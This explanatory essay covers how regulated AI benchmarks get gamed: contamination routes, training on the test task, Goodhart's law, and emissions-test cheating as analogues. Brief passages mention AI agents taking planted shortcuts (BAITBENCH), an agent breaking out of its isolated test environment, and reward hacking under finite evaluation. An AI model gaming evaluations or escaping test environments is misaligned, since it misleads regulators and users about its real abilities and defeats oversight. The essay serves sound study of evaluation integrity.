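# Gaming regulated AI benchmarks, and rules against training on test data

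## What benchmarks, test sets and contamination are

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare or approve AI models. Researchers devised benchmarks mostly to find out which of two methods worked better. A benchmark becomes regulated when its score has consequences under a law, an official standard or a binding code, for instance when a company needs a pass mark before it may sell a product. Developers then have a reason to game the benchmark, which means raising the score without improving the model's underlying ability. The most direct way is to train the model on the test questions. Whether a rule can stop this depends largely on how language models learn.

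### From raw text to a finished model

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). It acquires its abilities through training, in which a program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to fit very large collections of text. Most companies keep those collections secret, so the best worked example is Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which published all of its data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the stages in *Olmo 3*. In pretraining, the model is trained only to predict the next token, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens taken largely from web crawls and academic PDFs. Midtraining uses another 100 billion tokens, which the team selected to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The team also deliberately included examples of instructions and answers in this data. A further 50 or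 100 billion tokens teach the model to handle long documents. For the larger of the two models, these stages took about 47 days out of 56.

The remaining nine days went on post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into one that answers questions. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods of guessing whether a text was in a model's training data, defines the three phases of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on pairs of prompts and good responses. In preference optimisation, it trains on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it attempts problems, a fixed rule checks each answer, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely.

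The data for that last phase, reinforcement learning, consist of questions with checkable answers, as benchmarks do. The model practises answering any test question that gets into these data, whereas a test question in a web crawl is one page among billions. The later stages of training have also become more important. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

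### Why the questions have to be new

Machine learning evaluation divides data into a training set and a test set. Developers may use the training set however they like. The test set holds questions and answers that the model should not have seen in training, and models are ranked by their performance on it. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that researchers put test sets on the internet, although statistical theory calls for keeping them locked away. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions that anyone can download. Public test sets worked surprisingly well while models trained on labelled pictures. They are much less reliable now that models train on the web, where the tests are also posted.

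The score on those 14,042 questions matters because it predicts how the model will do on the other questions it will get, and that prediction fails if the model has stored the answers. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares two students who both score 92%, one by reasoning through every question and the other by using the answer key.

A test score alone does not show how much of it comes from memorised answers. Suppose a model can solve a share *p* of new questions and has memorised the answers to a share *c* of the test. If it gets every memorised question right, and the memorised questions are no easier than the rest, its expected score is *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*. With *p* at 60% and *c* at 30%, that is 72%, the same as for a model that has memorised nothing and can solve 72% of new questions. To tell the two apart, the evaluator has to learn *c* from another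 source, usually the developer. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) examined 30 models and found that only nine had enough public information for outsiders to judge how far their training data overlapped with test data.

### One question, six routes

Contamination means that information about the test reaches a model by a route that lets it score without the ability being tested. Copying is only one such route. Take an invented question from an invented medical benchmark:

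> A patient taking the new heart drug tarvolin has ringing in the ears and failing kidneys. Which of four enzymes, A to D, will laboratory work show that the drug blocks?

The examiners want to test reasoning from symptoms to causes. They based the question on a published case report, and when a laboratory identified enzyme C some months later, they entered C as the right answer.

The training data might include the question word for word with "C" beside it, because somebody posted the whole benchmark online. It might include a paraphrase or a Spanish version from a student forum. It might leave out the question but include the case report, which already named enzyme C as a suspect. It might include news of the laboratory's finding, so that the model can recall an answer it was supposed to predict. It might include thousands of practice questions with the same structure, in which ear trouble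 plus kidney trouble nearly always goes with the same enzyme. Even if the training data contains none of these, the model might use a search engine during the test to look up the answer.

Angulo and colleagues sort these routes into five types, counting verbatim and reworded questions as one. They first separate information that arrives during training from information that arrives during the test. They then divide the training routes by whether the information concerns the question itself, the material behind it, the event that settled its answer, or the whole population of similar questions. They order the types so that the usual remedy for each type fails against the next.

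| Type | What reaches the model | In the example | What closes the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question, in any wording | The posted question or the forum's version | Keeping the test set private; removing test questions and answers from training data |
| Derivative | The document behind the question | The case report | Tracing where the sources have appeared; questions that no single source answers |
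| Temporal | Later news that settles the answer | The laboratory's finding | Questions still open when the model's training data end |
| Distributional | A pattern common to many similar questions | The drill questions | Altered names and numbers that keep the problem intact; fresh questions from a published generator |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | The web search | Clearing answers out of the test environment, cutting network access, reading the logs |

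The paper's central claim is that a private test set closes only the direct route to contamination. If the tarvolin exam is kept secret, the case report is still in the journal. This is a serious problem in expert fields. Angulo and colleagues name clinical genomics, law and cybersecurity, where someone has to publish a fact before an examiner can write a question about it.

The claim is perhaps slightly too strong for the acquired type, since a search finds less when no answer key is online. But it can still find the case report, and sometimes the test environment itself contains the answer, as when a programming task comes with a version history that includes the fix. In the extreme case, an AI agent breaks out of the isolated environment. The paper offers no way to prevent that, only outside monitoring that would reveal it.

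Test questions are also hard to keep private, because an evaluator has to send them to a company's servers to test a model that runs there. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Balloccu and colleagues that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets just by evaluating closed models through their web interfaces.

Repeatedly querying the same hidden test is a leak with no obvious place among the five. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which measures how often AI agents take shortcuts planted in their tasks, lists it as a route through the evaluator. A developer who submits version after version and keeps whatever scores higher will gradually fit the model to that test, even if the questions stay secret. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting.

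The taxonomy is new, and Angulo and colleagues have not yet tested it on a broad set of documented cases. It is still the most useful one for rule-makers, because it sorts contamination by what would fix it. Developers do not yet report contamination by these types, and none of the 38 documents in the paper's audit of disclosures addressed all five.

### Accident, negligence and intent

None of these routes implies that anyone cheated. The *Proceedings of the Workshop on Data Contamination (CONDA)* (2024) describe developers inadvertently including evaluation data in training data, because unsupervised web crawlers collect some pages that contain benchmarks. Contamination is accidental if the developer took reasonable care, and negligent if an ordinary check would have caught the problem but the developer did not run it properly. It is intentional if the developer knowingly put the questions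 in, or found them there and left them. The score can be the same in all three cases.

It can be hard to tell whether contamination was deliberate, negligent or accidental. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found that one of Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning datasets contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team reports ZebraLogic scores, but it also runs a procedure for removing test questions and has since corrected the error. Deliberate cheating is unlikely, since the team itself published the data containing the copies. It is less clear whether the error was an accident or negligence, because software can find exact copies by comparing strings of text.

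Reworded copies are harder to remove than verbatim ones. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several developers' published cleaning procedures on the reworded duplicates they had found, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of them. A duty to take "reasonable steps" would therefore require rather little for paraphrases with the tools in general use, though it would require a lot for verbatim questions.

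Angulo and colleagues propose a form of disclosure that would help tell these situations apart. A developer may answer "unknown" to a question about contamination but should give the reason. "Unverifiable" means no reporter could know. "Not assessed" means the reporter could have checked but did not. "Withheld" means the reporter knows but is keeping the answer confidential.

### Test set and test task

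Researchers agree that developers should not train models on test questions; *BAITBENCH* calls doing so "the cardinal sin of ML evaluation". They agree much less about training on the test task, which means training on new examples of the same kind as those in the test. For example, the maker of a medical model might commission ten thousand new enzyme questions before the tarvolin exam. Whether this is cheating is debatable, since a teacher would consider the same practice revision.

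Ordinary preparation is easy to defend, because developers train a model on the job it will do, and a good benchmark resembles that job. On this view, they only need to keep the actual questions out of the training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes such a precaution for a model that works at a computer's command line. Its developers compared all 1,535 of their training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks that matched in meaning.

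Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, write that training on the test task is "not a malpractice", but show how it affects comparisons between models. They define the term broadly, and include choosing pretraining data according to which mixture does best on benchmarks. They split 56 models into older and newer groups at November 2023, around when developers' reports began to mention such methods. For the same amount of pretraining computation, the newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of multi-step arithmetic problems.

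Then they gave every model the same extra training on the relevant kind of task, roughly 100,000 examples for MMLU and 600,000 for GSM8K. The gap shrank until it was no longer statistically significant. They also gave task training to older models alone, which produced a lead much like the one the newer models had shown. The models are now old and the first comparison is observational, but the second experiment makes it hard to attribute the gap to better general ability.

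Spiesberger and colleagues argue more strongly that contamination distorts scores. They trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, including the half the model had not trained on. Accuracy on a related benchmark stayed flat. They call this shallow generalization, meaning that the model gets better at the benchmark but not at the wider skill. The evidence that the wider skill did not improve is weaker than it looks, because Olmo 3 was close to chance on the related benchmark before this training and may have lacked the basic ability it needed to improve.

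The two groups also differ on what counts as contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. One of their examples is a function that flattens a nested list, which matches a question in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems. By their definition, every MBPP question has at least one duplicate in the Olmo data. But exercises like flattening a list are common in programming courses, so someone else could see the same data as ordinary Python training.

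Whether prior access counts as contamination depends on the claim attached to the score. According to Angulo and colleagues, it does when it lets a system reach the score by a route other than the capability claimed. Ten thousand practice questions are fair preparation if the tarvolin exam certifies that a model can answer enzyme questions, but they may well have spoiled the exam if it certifies diagnostic reasoning. To check, an evaluator can change the names and numbers in the questions, add clauses that don't affect the answers, and compare the new score with the original. A drop larger than chance would explain is evidence, though not proof, that the model relied on the pattern of the questions.

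### When a regulator relies on the score

Researchers can tolerate a fair amount of this. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies and concluded that scores can improve while the abilities behind them remain uncertain. Researchers usually respond by treating old benchmarks with suspicion and building new ones. Regulators have less freedom to do so. Once a rule names a benchmark, companies have a financial stake in the result, and Goodhart's law starts to apply, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control.

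A regulator may also need reliable absolute scores in order to apply a pass mark, and benchmarks were never very good at providing them. According to the Max Planck essay, the order of models has often carried over from one dataset to another, but their absolute scores have not. This matters less to researchers, who mostly want the order. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving every model the same extra training before testing. That makes comparisons fair, but it does not transfer easily to approval, because the company sells the model as it was before the extra training.

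Enforcing a ban on training on test data also requires proof. A researcher who suspects contamination can discount the result, but a regulator who wants to refuse approval or impose a fine has to show that a breach took place, usually against a company that holds the training data and disputes the charge. Even if everyone obeyed the ban, it would leave gaps, because it covers only training on the test set itself. The maker of the tarvolin model could comply fully and still train on the case report, the laboratory's announcement and ten thousand enzyme questions.

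## Theory: why a measure weakens when a rule depends on it

A regulator who sets a pass mark on a benchmark assumes that high-scoring models will still be the capable ones after the rule takes effect. Social scientists have doubted this kind of assumption since the 1970s, and economists and mathematicians have since worked out some of the conditions under which it fails. Scores can become a worse guide to ability even when every developer is honest.

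### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In a 1975 paper on the United Kingdom's experience, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Suppose a central bank notices that spending rises and falls with the total held in one kind of bank deposit, and tries to restrain spending by capping those deposits. Customers move their money into accounts outside the cap, and the total no longer tracks spending.

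The social scientist Donald Campbell had a similar worry about the statistics that governments use to judge social programmes. The more a society relies on an indicator for its decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that Campbell arguably had the idea before Goodhart. Campbell's law also goes further than Goodhart's, because he expected the use of an indicator to damage the activity being measured as well as the indicator itself. An AI company that moves its engineers from research to test preparation gets a misleading score and probably a worse model.

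The best-known wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces it from Goodhart through a reformulation by Keith Hoskin to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who popularised it in 1997 when writing about audits of British universities. This wording is also the least careful, because it allows no exceptions. Goodhart described only a tendency, and under some of the assumptions below a measure stays useful however hard people select on it.

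### Four ways for the link to break

Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In their basic model, a regulator cannot observe the goal, so it sets a threshold (a pass mark) for the proxy and permits everything that reaches it. They distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high proxy value also selects for noise. The top model on a leaderboard is usually good, but it has usually also been lucky, perhaps because the test happened to include topics it knew.

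The extremal variant occurs when selection pushes the proxy into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. A benchmark with a faulty answer key has a similar flaw. If 4% of the official answers are wrong, this hardly matters while models score between 40% and 80%. But a model that answers every question correctly will score about 96%, so any model above that is reproducing some of the examiners' mistakes. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between these two variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It rates the extremal variant as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

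Causal failures come from the regulator's own intervention. Suppose that models with high marks on the tarvolin exam also do well in clinics, because both results come from broad medical training. The regulator sees the correlation and requires every developer to add exam-style practice questions to the training data. Marks go up, but clinical performance may not, because practice in the exam format didn't make the models good in clinics. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a close parallel in schools, where teaching general test-taking skills will probably make pupils' results on two different tests correlate less than before.

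In the adversarial variant, another party acts on goals that differ from the regulator's. Manheim and Garrabrant call one form of this the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people started breeding them. The regulator creates the motive by offering the reward. The other party then looks for something that affects the measure but that the regulator ignored because it used to be constant. On a new benchmark, the share of memorised answers starts near zero for every model. Once a licence depends on the result, a developer has a reason to increase that share.

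A ban on training on the test set therefore covers only part of the adversarial variant. Even if every developer obeyed the ban, the luck of the top model, the faulty answer key and the mistaken training requirement would remain.

### The best of a thousand models

The regressional variant is easy to calculate. Suppose each model's score is its ability plus noise, and the two are independent and normally distributed, each with mean zero and variance 1. The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score among 1,000 models will be around 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6.

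Ability and noise have the same distribution here, so on average each makes up half of any given score. The winner's expected ability is therefore about 2.3.

| Models tested | Average best score | Expected ability of that model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The selection still helped a lot, since a model picked at random would have an expected ability of zero. But choosing by true ability would have produced a model at 3.2, and the published score is twice the winner's true ability. The gap between that score and the winner's ability also grows with the number of attempts. The arithmetic is the same whether a thousand companies submit one model each or one company submits a thousand versions, which is a reason to limit submissions.

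On a new test with fresh noise, the winner's score would fall on average from 4.6 to 2.3, even though no one cheated in this example. A drop on new questions is therefore weak evidence of a breach if the regulator singled out the model for its high first score.

Half is a large share for noise, and whether it is realistic depends on what the noise includes. For a model that gets 80% of questions right, random variation in which questions are chosen gives the score a standard error of about 4 percentage points on a 100-question test, and about a third of a point on a test as long as MMLU. But a longer test doesn't reduce the gap between answering multiple-choice questions and doing the job that the regulator cares about. That gap wouldn't show up as a drop on a retest either, because the new questions would have the same defect.

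Manheim and Garrabrant write that this form of the law "cannot be avoided", while *Embedded Agency* describes it as apparently the easiest form to beat, using Bayes' rule. The two positions are compatible because a regulator who knows how noisy the test is can halve every score in the example to get a correct estimate of ability, but will still sometimes approve the wrong model.

If ability and error are independent, the share is the variance of ability divided by the variance of the score. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption of independence. For normal variables, with ability varying more than the error, they prove that expected ability above a very high threshold approaches a fixed fraction of the threshold, (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*), where *a* is the variance of ability, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the fraction is 67% if the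 two are independent. It falls to 62.5% if *c* is 0.5, meaning that abler models tend to have more inflated scores, and rises to 75% if *c* is −0.5. Expected ability still rises with the threshold in all three cases, although the correlation between ability and score among the selected models falls towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this a benign Goodhart's law.

### When further selection backfires

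The result is benign because extreme values are very rare under a normal distribution. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. They assume the error is independent of ability, keep the top fraction of candidates by score, and examine what happens as that fraction shrinks.

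If errors and abilities are both normally distributed, the correlation between score and ability among those selected approaches zero as selection tightens, but extremely slowly. If ability has an upper limit and errors follow an exponential distribution, expected ability rises to a plateau, so further selection is useless but harmless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law. If ability has an upper limit and errors follow a power law, under which very large errors are uncommon but not vanishingly rare, expected ability rises at first, then falls sharply, and in the limit returns to the average of the original pool. Among those selected, a higher score then goes with lower ability, which they call a strong Goodhart's law.

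Intuitively, the reversal happens because the weak models that pass a high threshold tend to pass it by more than the strong ones do, and so take the top places. A weak model needs a larger error than a strong one to pass the same threshold, and under a power law, errors that exceed a large amount exceed it on average by a margin proportional to that amount.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough guide to how selective one can safely be in this unfavourable case. If score and ability have a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than the top 49% may be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99 the limit is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. These figures should concern anyone who uses a benchmark to choose a winner, but they hold only for errors with heavy tails. Where ability has a heavier tail than the error, the score becomes an excellent guide to ability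 among the top scorers.

Benchmark scores stop at 100%, so no regulator will reach these mathematical limits. In practice, it matters whether a very high score is more likely to come from great ability or from a large error. Luck with the questions is averaged over many items, so its distribution has a light tail, meaning that large errors from luck are rare. Memorisation may have a heavier tail, because most models may have memorised few answers while a handful may have memorised thousands.

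Suppose that, in the earlier example, 10 of the 1,000 models have memorised enough of the test to add 5 to their scores, and are otherwise typical. The best of those ten will score about 7.2 on average, against 4.6 for the best of the other models, and will nearly always win. Its expected ability is only 1.1, because it is the best of ten rather than of a thousand. Cheating by 1% of the models has halved the winner's expected ability. If a regulator instead accepted the top 30%, the same cheating would barely change the expected ability of the accepted models.

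The problem may be worse if the least able models have the largest errors, as they might when weak developers have the most to gain from gaming. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which ability follows an exponential distribution and error follows a power law that tends to produce larger errors when ability is low. As the threshold rises, the expected ability of the models that pass falls below the original pool's average and towards the minimum. With normal distributions and the same negative relationship between ability and error, a high score implied more ability. Majka and El-Mhamdi chose the exponential and power-law distributions to make the proof work, so the example shows that such a collapse is possible, but not how common it is.

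### How a developer divides its effort

Developers can also cause these errors themselves, and the standard explanation of why they would comes from the economics of employment. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider a principal who wants several things from an agent but can measure only some of them. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test results. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to teach the basic skills on the test, and the paper mentions a teacher who was caught in 1989 passing test answers to her classes.

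The argument carries over to a developer with two uses for its engineers' time. It can spend *r* months on real improvement and *s* months on test-specific work, which might mean anything from drilling the question format to training on the questions themselves. A month of real improvement adds *p* points to the score and is worth *v* in extra sales. A month of test-specific work adds *q* points and nothing else. Each point on the score earns a reward *α*, and the cost of effort, *C*, depends only on the total number of months. The developer therefore maximises

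(*αp* + *v*)*r* + *αqs* − *C*(*r* + *s*).

A month of either activity costs the same, so the developer spends every month on the one with the higher return. Suppose that test-specific work raises the score more per month than real improvement does, so that *q* is larger than *p*. The developer then works on real improvement only while *α* is below *v*/(*q* − *p*).

Suppose a month of real work adds 1 point and £3 million in sales, while a month of test-specific work adds 4 points and no sales. At a reward of £500,000 a point, real work brings in £3.5 million a month and test-specific work £2 million. At £2 million a point, the figures are £5 million and £8 million. Test-specific work becomes more profitable once the reward exceeds £1 million a point. A benchmark can therefore work well for years as a research tool and fail soon after a law raises the stakes, even though neither the test nor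 the developers' honesty has changed. In reality, both activities have diminishing returns, so developers would shift their effort gradually.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that in their version the best contract may pay a fixed wage and ignore measured performance, even if the agent is indifferent to risk. The proof assumes that the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, that the agent can shift effort freely between tasks, and that the agent is willing to do some work without any incentive. Under those conditions, any positive reward for the measured task draws all effort away from the unmeasured one. For AI, the nearest equivalent to the fixed wage would be a duty to publish a score that carries no consequences. The assumption that the agent will do some work without an incentive seems reasonable for companies whose customers pay for useful models. It is weaker for qualities that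 customers cannot see or do not pay for, such as some kinds of safety, and those are often what a regulator wants to test.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that the reward should be larger when work on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier. A company that builds good tools for finding its model's errors on a benchmark may well use them to find errors elsewhere, but memorising the benchmark's answers does not help it find those other errors.

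They also point out that a principal can encourage a task without rewarding it, by making the alternatives less attractive. Employers restrict outside work most severely when the inside work is hard to measure. This argument is probably the best theoretical case for a ban on training on test questions. In the example, a ban with an expected penalty of £3 million for each month of test-specific work would raise the switching point from £1 million to £2 million a point. The regulator could then give the score more weight before gaming became profitable. If developers expect no one to catch them, the expected penalty is zero and the ban does not deter those who respond only to money.

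Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the same model to an AI system instead of the company behind it. They assume that quality has more dimensions than the evaluation covers, that the system has limited resources, and that it responds at least partly to the evaluation. Under these assumptions, the system puts too little effort into whatever the evaluation doesn't cover. They credit the substance of this result to Holmstrom and Milgrom.

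Wang and Huang add a result about AI agents that use tools, such as a browser or a database. They assume that a fixed share of all pairs of tools creates a new way to go wrong. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of tools, from 45 pairs for 10 tools to 4,950 for 100. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of quality dimensions under test falls towards zero. This is a reason to expect fixed benchmarks to cover less of what agents do as agents become more complicated. But the theorem gives every dimension equal weight, and a short test of the few combinations that matter most might still catch most of the harm. Wang and Huang also claim that distortion must grow as coverage falls, but their first proposition proves only that some distortion exists.

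### Just short of the pass mark

The developer in the example earned the same amount for every extra point. With a pass mark, most extra points bring no reward and the one that reaches the mark brings a large one, which changes who has a reason to game the test.

Suppose the pass mark is 70 and a model's score varies from one test run to the next with a standard deviation of 2 points. If its expected score is 70, one extra point raises its chance of passing from 50% to 69%. If its expected score is 64, the same point raises the chance from 0.1% to 0.6%, and at 76 the model will almost certainly pass anyway. A developer who must spend resources on each extra point will therefore do so mainly when its model is close to the mark. This includes models slightly above 70, which might still fail by chance.

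The pattern is sharper when scores do not vary by chance. When a licence is worth *R* and each artificial point costs *k*, gaming is profitable if and only if the model's honest score is less than *R*/*k* points below the pass mark. With a pass mark of 70, a licence worth £20 million and a cost of £4 million a point, only developers whose models had honest scores between 65 and 70 would cheat.

Training on the test set may not fit this account very well, because a developer who has the answers can add thirty points about as easily as three. The risk of discovery might still deter a developer far below the mark, since a jump from 40 to 71 would raise suspicions that a rise from 68 to 71 would not. The prediction that cheating will cluster among developers just below the mark is therefore fairly likely to hold for laborious methods, such as drilling the question format. For copied answers,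 it depends on whether anyone checks sudden improvements.

### The case for announcing the questions

The arguments so far seem to favour secret tests. The main counterargument comes from the economist Edward Lazear, whose *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) compares exams to the policing of speed limits. Suppose the police can patrol only a tenth of a road. If they hide, drivers compare the time saved by speeding with a tenth of the fine, and if the fine is too low they will speed everywhere. If the police announce where they are, drivers will at least slow down on that tenth.

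Suppose a course covers 1,000 skills and the exam tests 100 of them. Learning a skill takes 2 units of effort, and a correct answer is worth 10 units of effort to the student. If the exam is secret, each skill has a one-in-ten chance of appearing and an expected value of 1, so the student learns nothing. If the teacher announces the 100 skills, each is worth 10 and the student learns them all. If a skill took only 0.5 units to learn, the student would learn all 1,000 under secrecy but only the 100 announced skills under disclosure. Disclosure leads to more learning when the effort a skill takes is between its expected value under secrecy and its full value on the test. Lazear therefore recommends exact requirements for students who find learning difficult and a vaguer standard for abler ones.

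The argument assumes that learning an announced item is worth something in itself, which is not true for most benchmarks of general ability. A pupil who learns a hundred French words because they are on the test has still learned some French. But a medical model that memorizes "C" as the answer to the tarvolin question has learned nothing that would help a patient, because the question was only a sample of the reasoning the examiners cared about.

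It can hold where the test items are themselves the requirement. A regulator might have a list of forty dangerous chemicals that no model may help to synthesise. Training a model to refuse all forty is useful even if it learns nothing else, and a secret list might lead a careless developer to prepare for none of them. Even so, the developer would need to train the model to refuse help with each chemical however the request is worded, not only to refuse the forty published prompts.

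Lazear's recommendation also depends on how burdensome compliance and monitoring are. Leading AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to improve reasoning and coding, which puts them in the position of the able student and favours secrecy. A small firm facing a vague standard for some expensive property might give up, and precise requirements could help there. The police hide or announce themselves only because they cannot be everywhere, whereas an evaluator can fairly easily put another thousand questions to a model once they exist. The scarce resource is the expert time needed to write them. That favours testing more topics over announcing which topics the test will cover, although secret questions lose their value if they leak.

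Regulators can announce the skills a test covers and keep the questions private. This preserves most of the appeal of Lazear's argument, because developers know what to work on and cannot score well by memorizing answers. It does not stop them from training on the test task, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found can account for much of the difference between older and newer models. The regulator may not mind such training if the announced skills are the ones it wants.

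### The missing quantities

None of these models gives the size of the effect. The selection calculation depends on the ratio of noise to ability, and the halving in the example came from assuming the two were equal. The effort model depends on how much easier it is to raise a score through test-specific work, which companies have little reason to disclose. The theorems about tails require the distribution of errors among the very best models. Majka and El-Mhamdi acknowledge that in real settings nobody observes either the goal or the error, and they propose measuring tails in practice as future work.

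In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that no one can locate in advance the point at which further optimisation becomes harmful. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation as a matter of principle, and they consider the strong form of Goodhart's law the plausible default. Their choice of default is a judgement about which conditions are likely, since the same mathematics yields benign results when errors have light tails. Their claim that the harmful point cannot be located in advance is more secure, and it means that a regulator cannot set a pass mark just below that point. The regulator can still discover afterwards that optimisation has become harmful, if it keeps a second measure that developers did not prepare for.

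Researchers have measured such a curve in at least one setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes experiments that optimised language models against an imperfect automatic scorer while a better scorer tracked the real gains. The paper advises caution in extrapolating from the results, because the models were too weak to manipulate the scorer deliberately, and the pattern might break down for models that could. Companies facing a regulated benchmark can manipulate it deliberately. Estimating how much they would distort a score requires cases where somebody could compare the official figure with what it was supposed to measure.

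## How regulated measures were gamed in other fields

Several fields outside AI have both an official measurement and a second measurement of the same thing that the regulated party had no reason to influence. A car's fuel use can be measured on the road as well as in the test laboratory, and satellites can measure air pollution over a city whether or not its air monitor is running.

A gap between the two readings does not prove gaming. Laboratories have no headwinds or traffic jams, so cars would use more fuel on the road than in the test even if every manufacturer were honest. The more convincing studies look for a gap that changes with the incentive to cheat, such as one that widens after a rule takes effect or appears only on days when nobody is measuring.

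### Cases that a second measure exposed

In the best-known case, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test, from signs such as a steering wheel that never turned, and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. American regulators announced in 2015 that some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. University researchers had noticed the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment on board.

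Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, studied a more ordinary and much more widespread form of gaming, in response to the European Union's limit on the average carbon emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. The EU announced the limit in 2007 and phased it in between 2012 and 2015. No manufacturer met the limit at the time of the announcement, and if they had all left their cars unchanged, they would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per vehicle. Several countries also began to tax cars according to the same official emissions ratings.

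The rating came from a laboratory test in which a professional driver follows a fixed series of speeds on a treadmill for cars. The manufacturers funded the test laboratories, and the rules did not explicitly forbid them to modify the test car. According to media and industry accounts, they taped over seams in the bodywork, removed side mirrors and roof racks, and over-inflated the tyres.

For the second measure, Reynaert and Sallee used fuel-card records of 24 million fill-ups by 266,000 drivers in the Netherlands, each showing the litres bought and the odometer reading. Until 2006, cars used roughly 12% to 20% more fuel on the road than the official rating implied. For models released in 2014, the gap was almost 55%. Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 km to less than 4, while consumption on the road fell only from 6.5 litres in 2008 to 5.9 in 2014. Reynaert and Sallee estimate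 that about 65% of the official improvement since the policy began was false.

Most of the original gap probably came from ordinary driving, so only its growth is evidence of gaming. The growth might have had other causes, such as worse traffic or a change in which models people bought. But the gap still grew when Reynaert and Sallee compared cars of the same model and adjusted for the month and the distance driven. Adjusting for the car's age as well lowered the 2014 estimate from about 41 points to 34. If people simply drove efficient cars less carefully, the gap should have grown faster for diesels, which are about 30% more efficient, but it did not. The study cannot settle the cause as an experiment could, because it had no group of cars exempt from the rule and the rule took effect gradually. Still, the gap grew at every manufacturer, and gaming is by far the most likely explanation.

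Car buyers may have gained when manufacturers gamed fuel ratings. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, gaming saved manufacturers so much that lower prices outweighed the harm to buyers from misleading ratings. They put the climate cost at $1.2 billion a year between 2010 and 2014. A regulator therefore can't count on customers to complain when a company games a test, because the customers may be better off.

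In the air pollution case, the official readings may all have been correct. The US Clean Air Act sets national limits on air pollution, but many monitors run only one day in six. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that the air in monitored areas was significantly worse on the days when the monitors were off. Neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, so there is hardly any innocent explanation.

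Zou found that the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days came from short-term reductions on monitored days, mainly in polluted periods when a city was at risk of breaking the limit. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the counties with the largest gaps tended to have wood product manufacturing and mining.

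Education researchers check gains on state tests against a national test that has no consequences for schools. Stephen Klein and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, did this in 2000 for Texas, where schools' reputations and managers' jobs depended on the state test. Gains on the state test were several times as large as gains on the national one. It is hard to say how much of the difference was due to gaming, because some teachers drilled the format of the state test, but others may just have taught the state's syllabus, which the national test covered less well. Training an AI model on the test task creates the same ambiguity.

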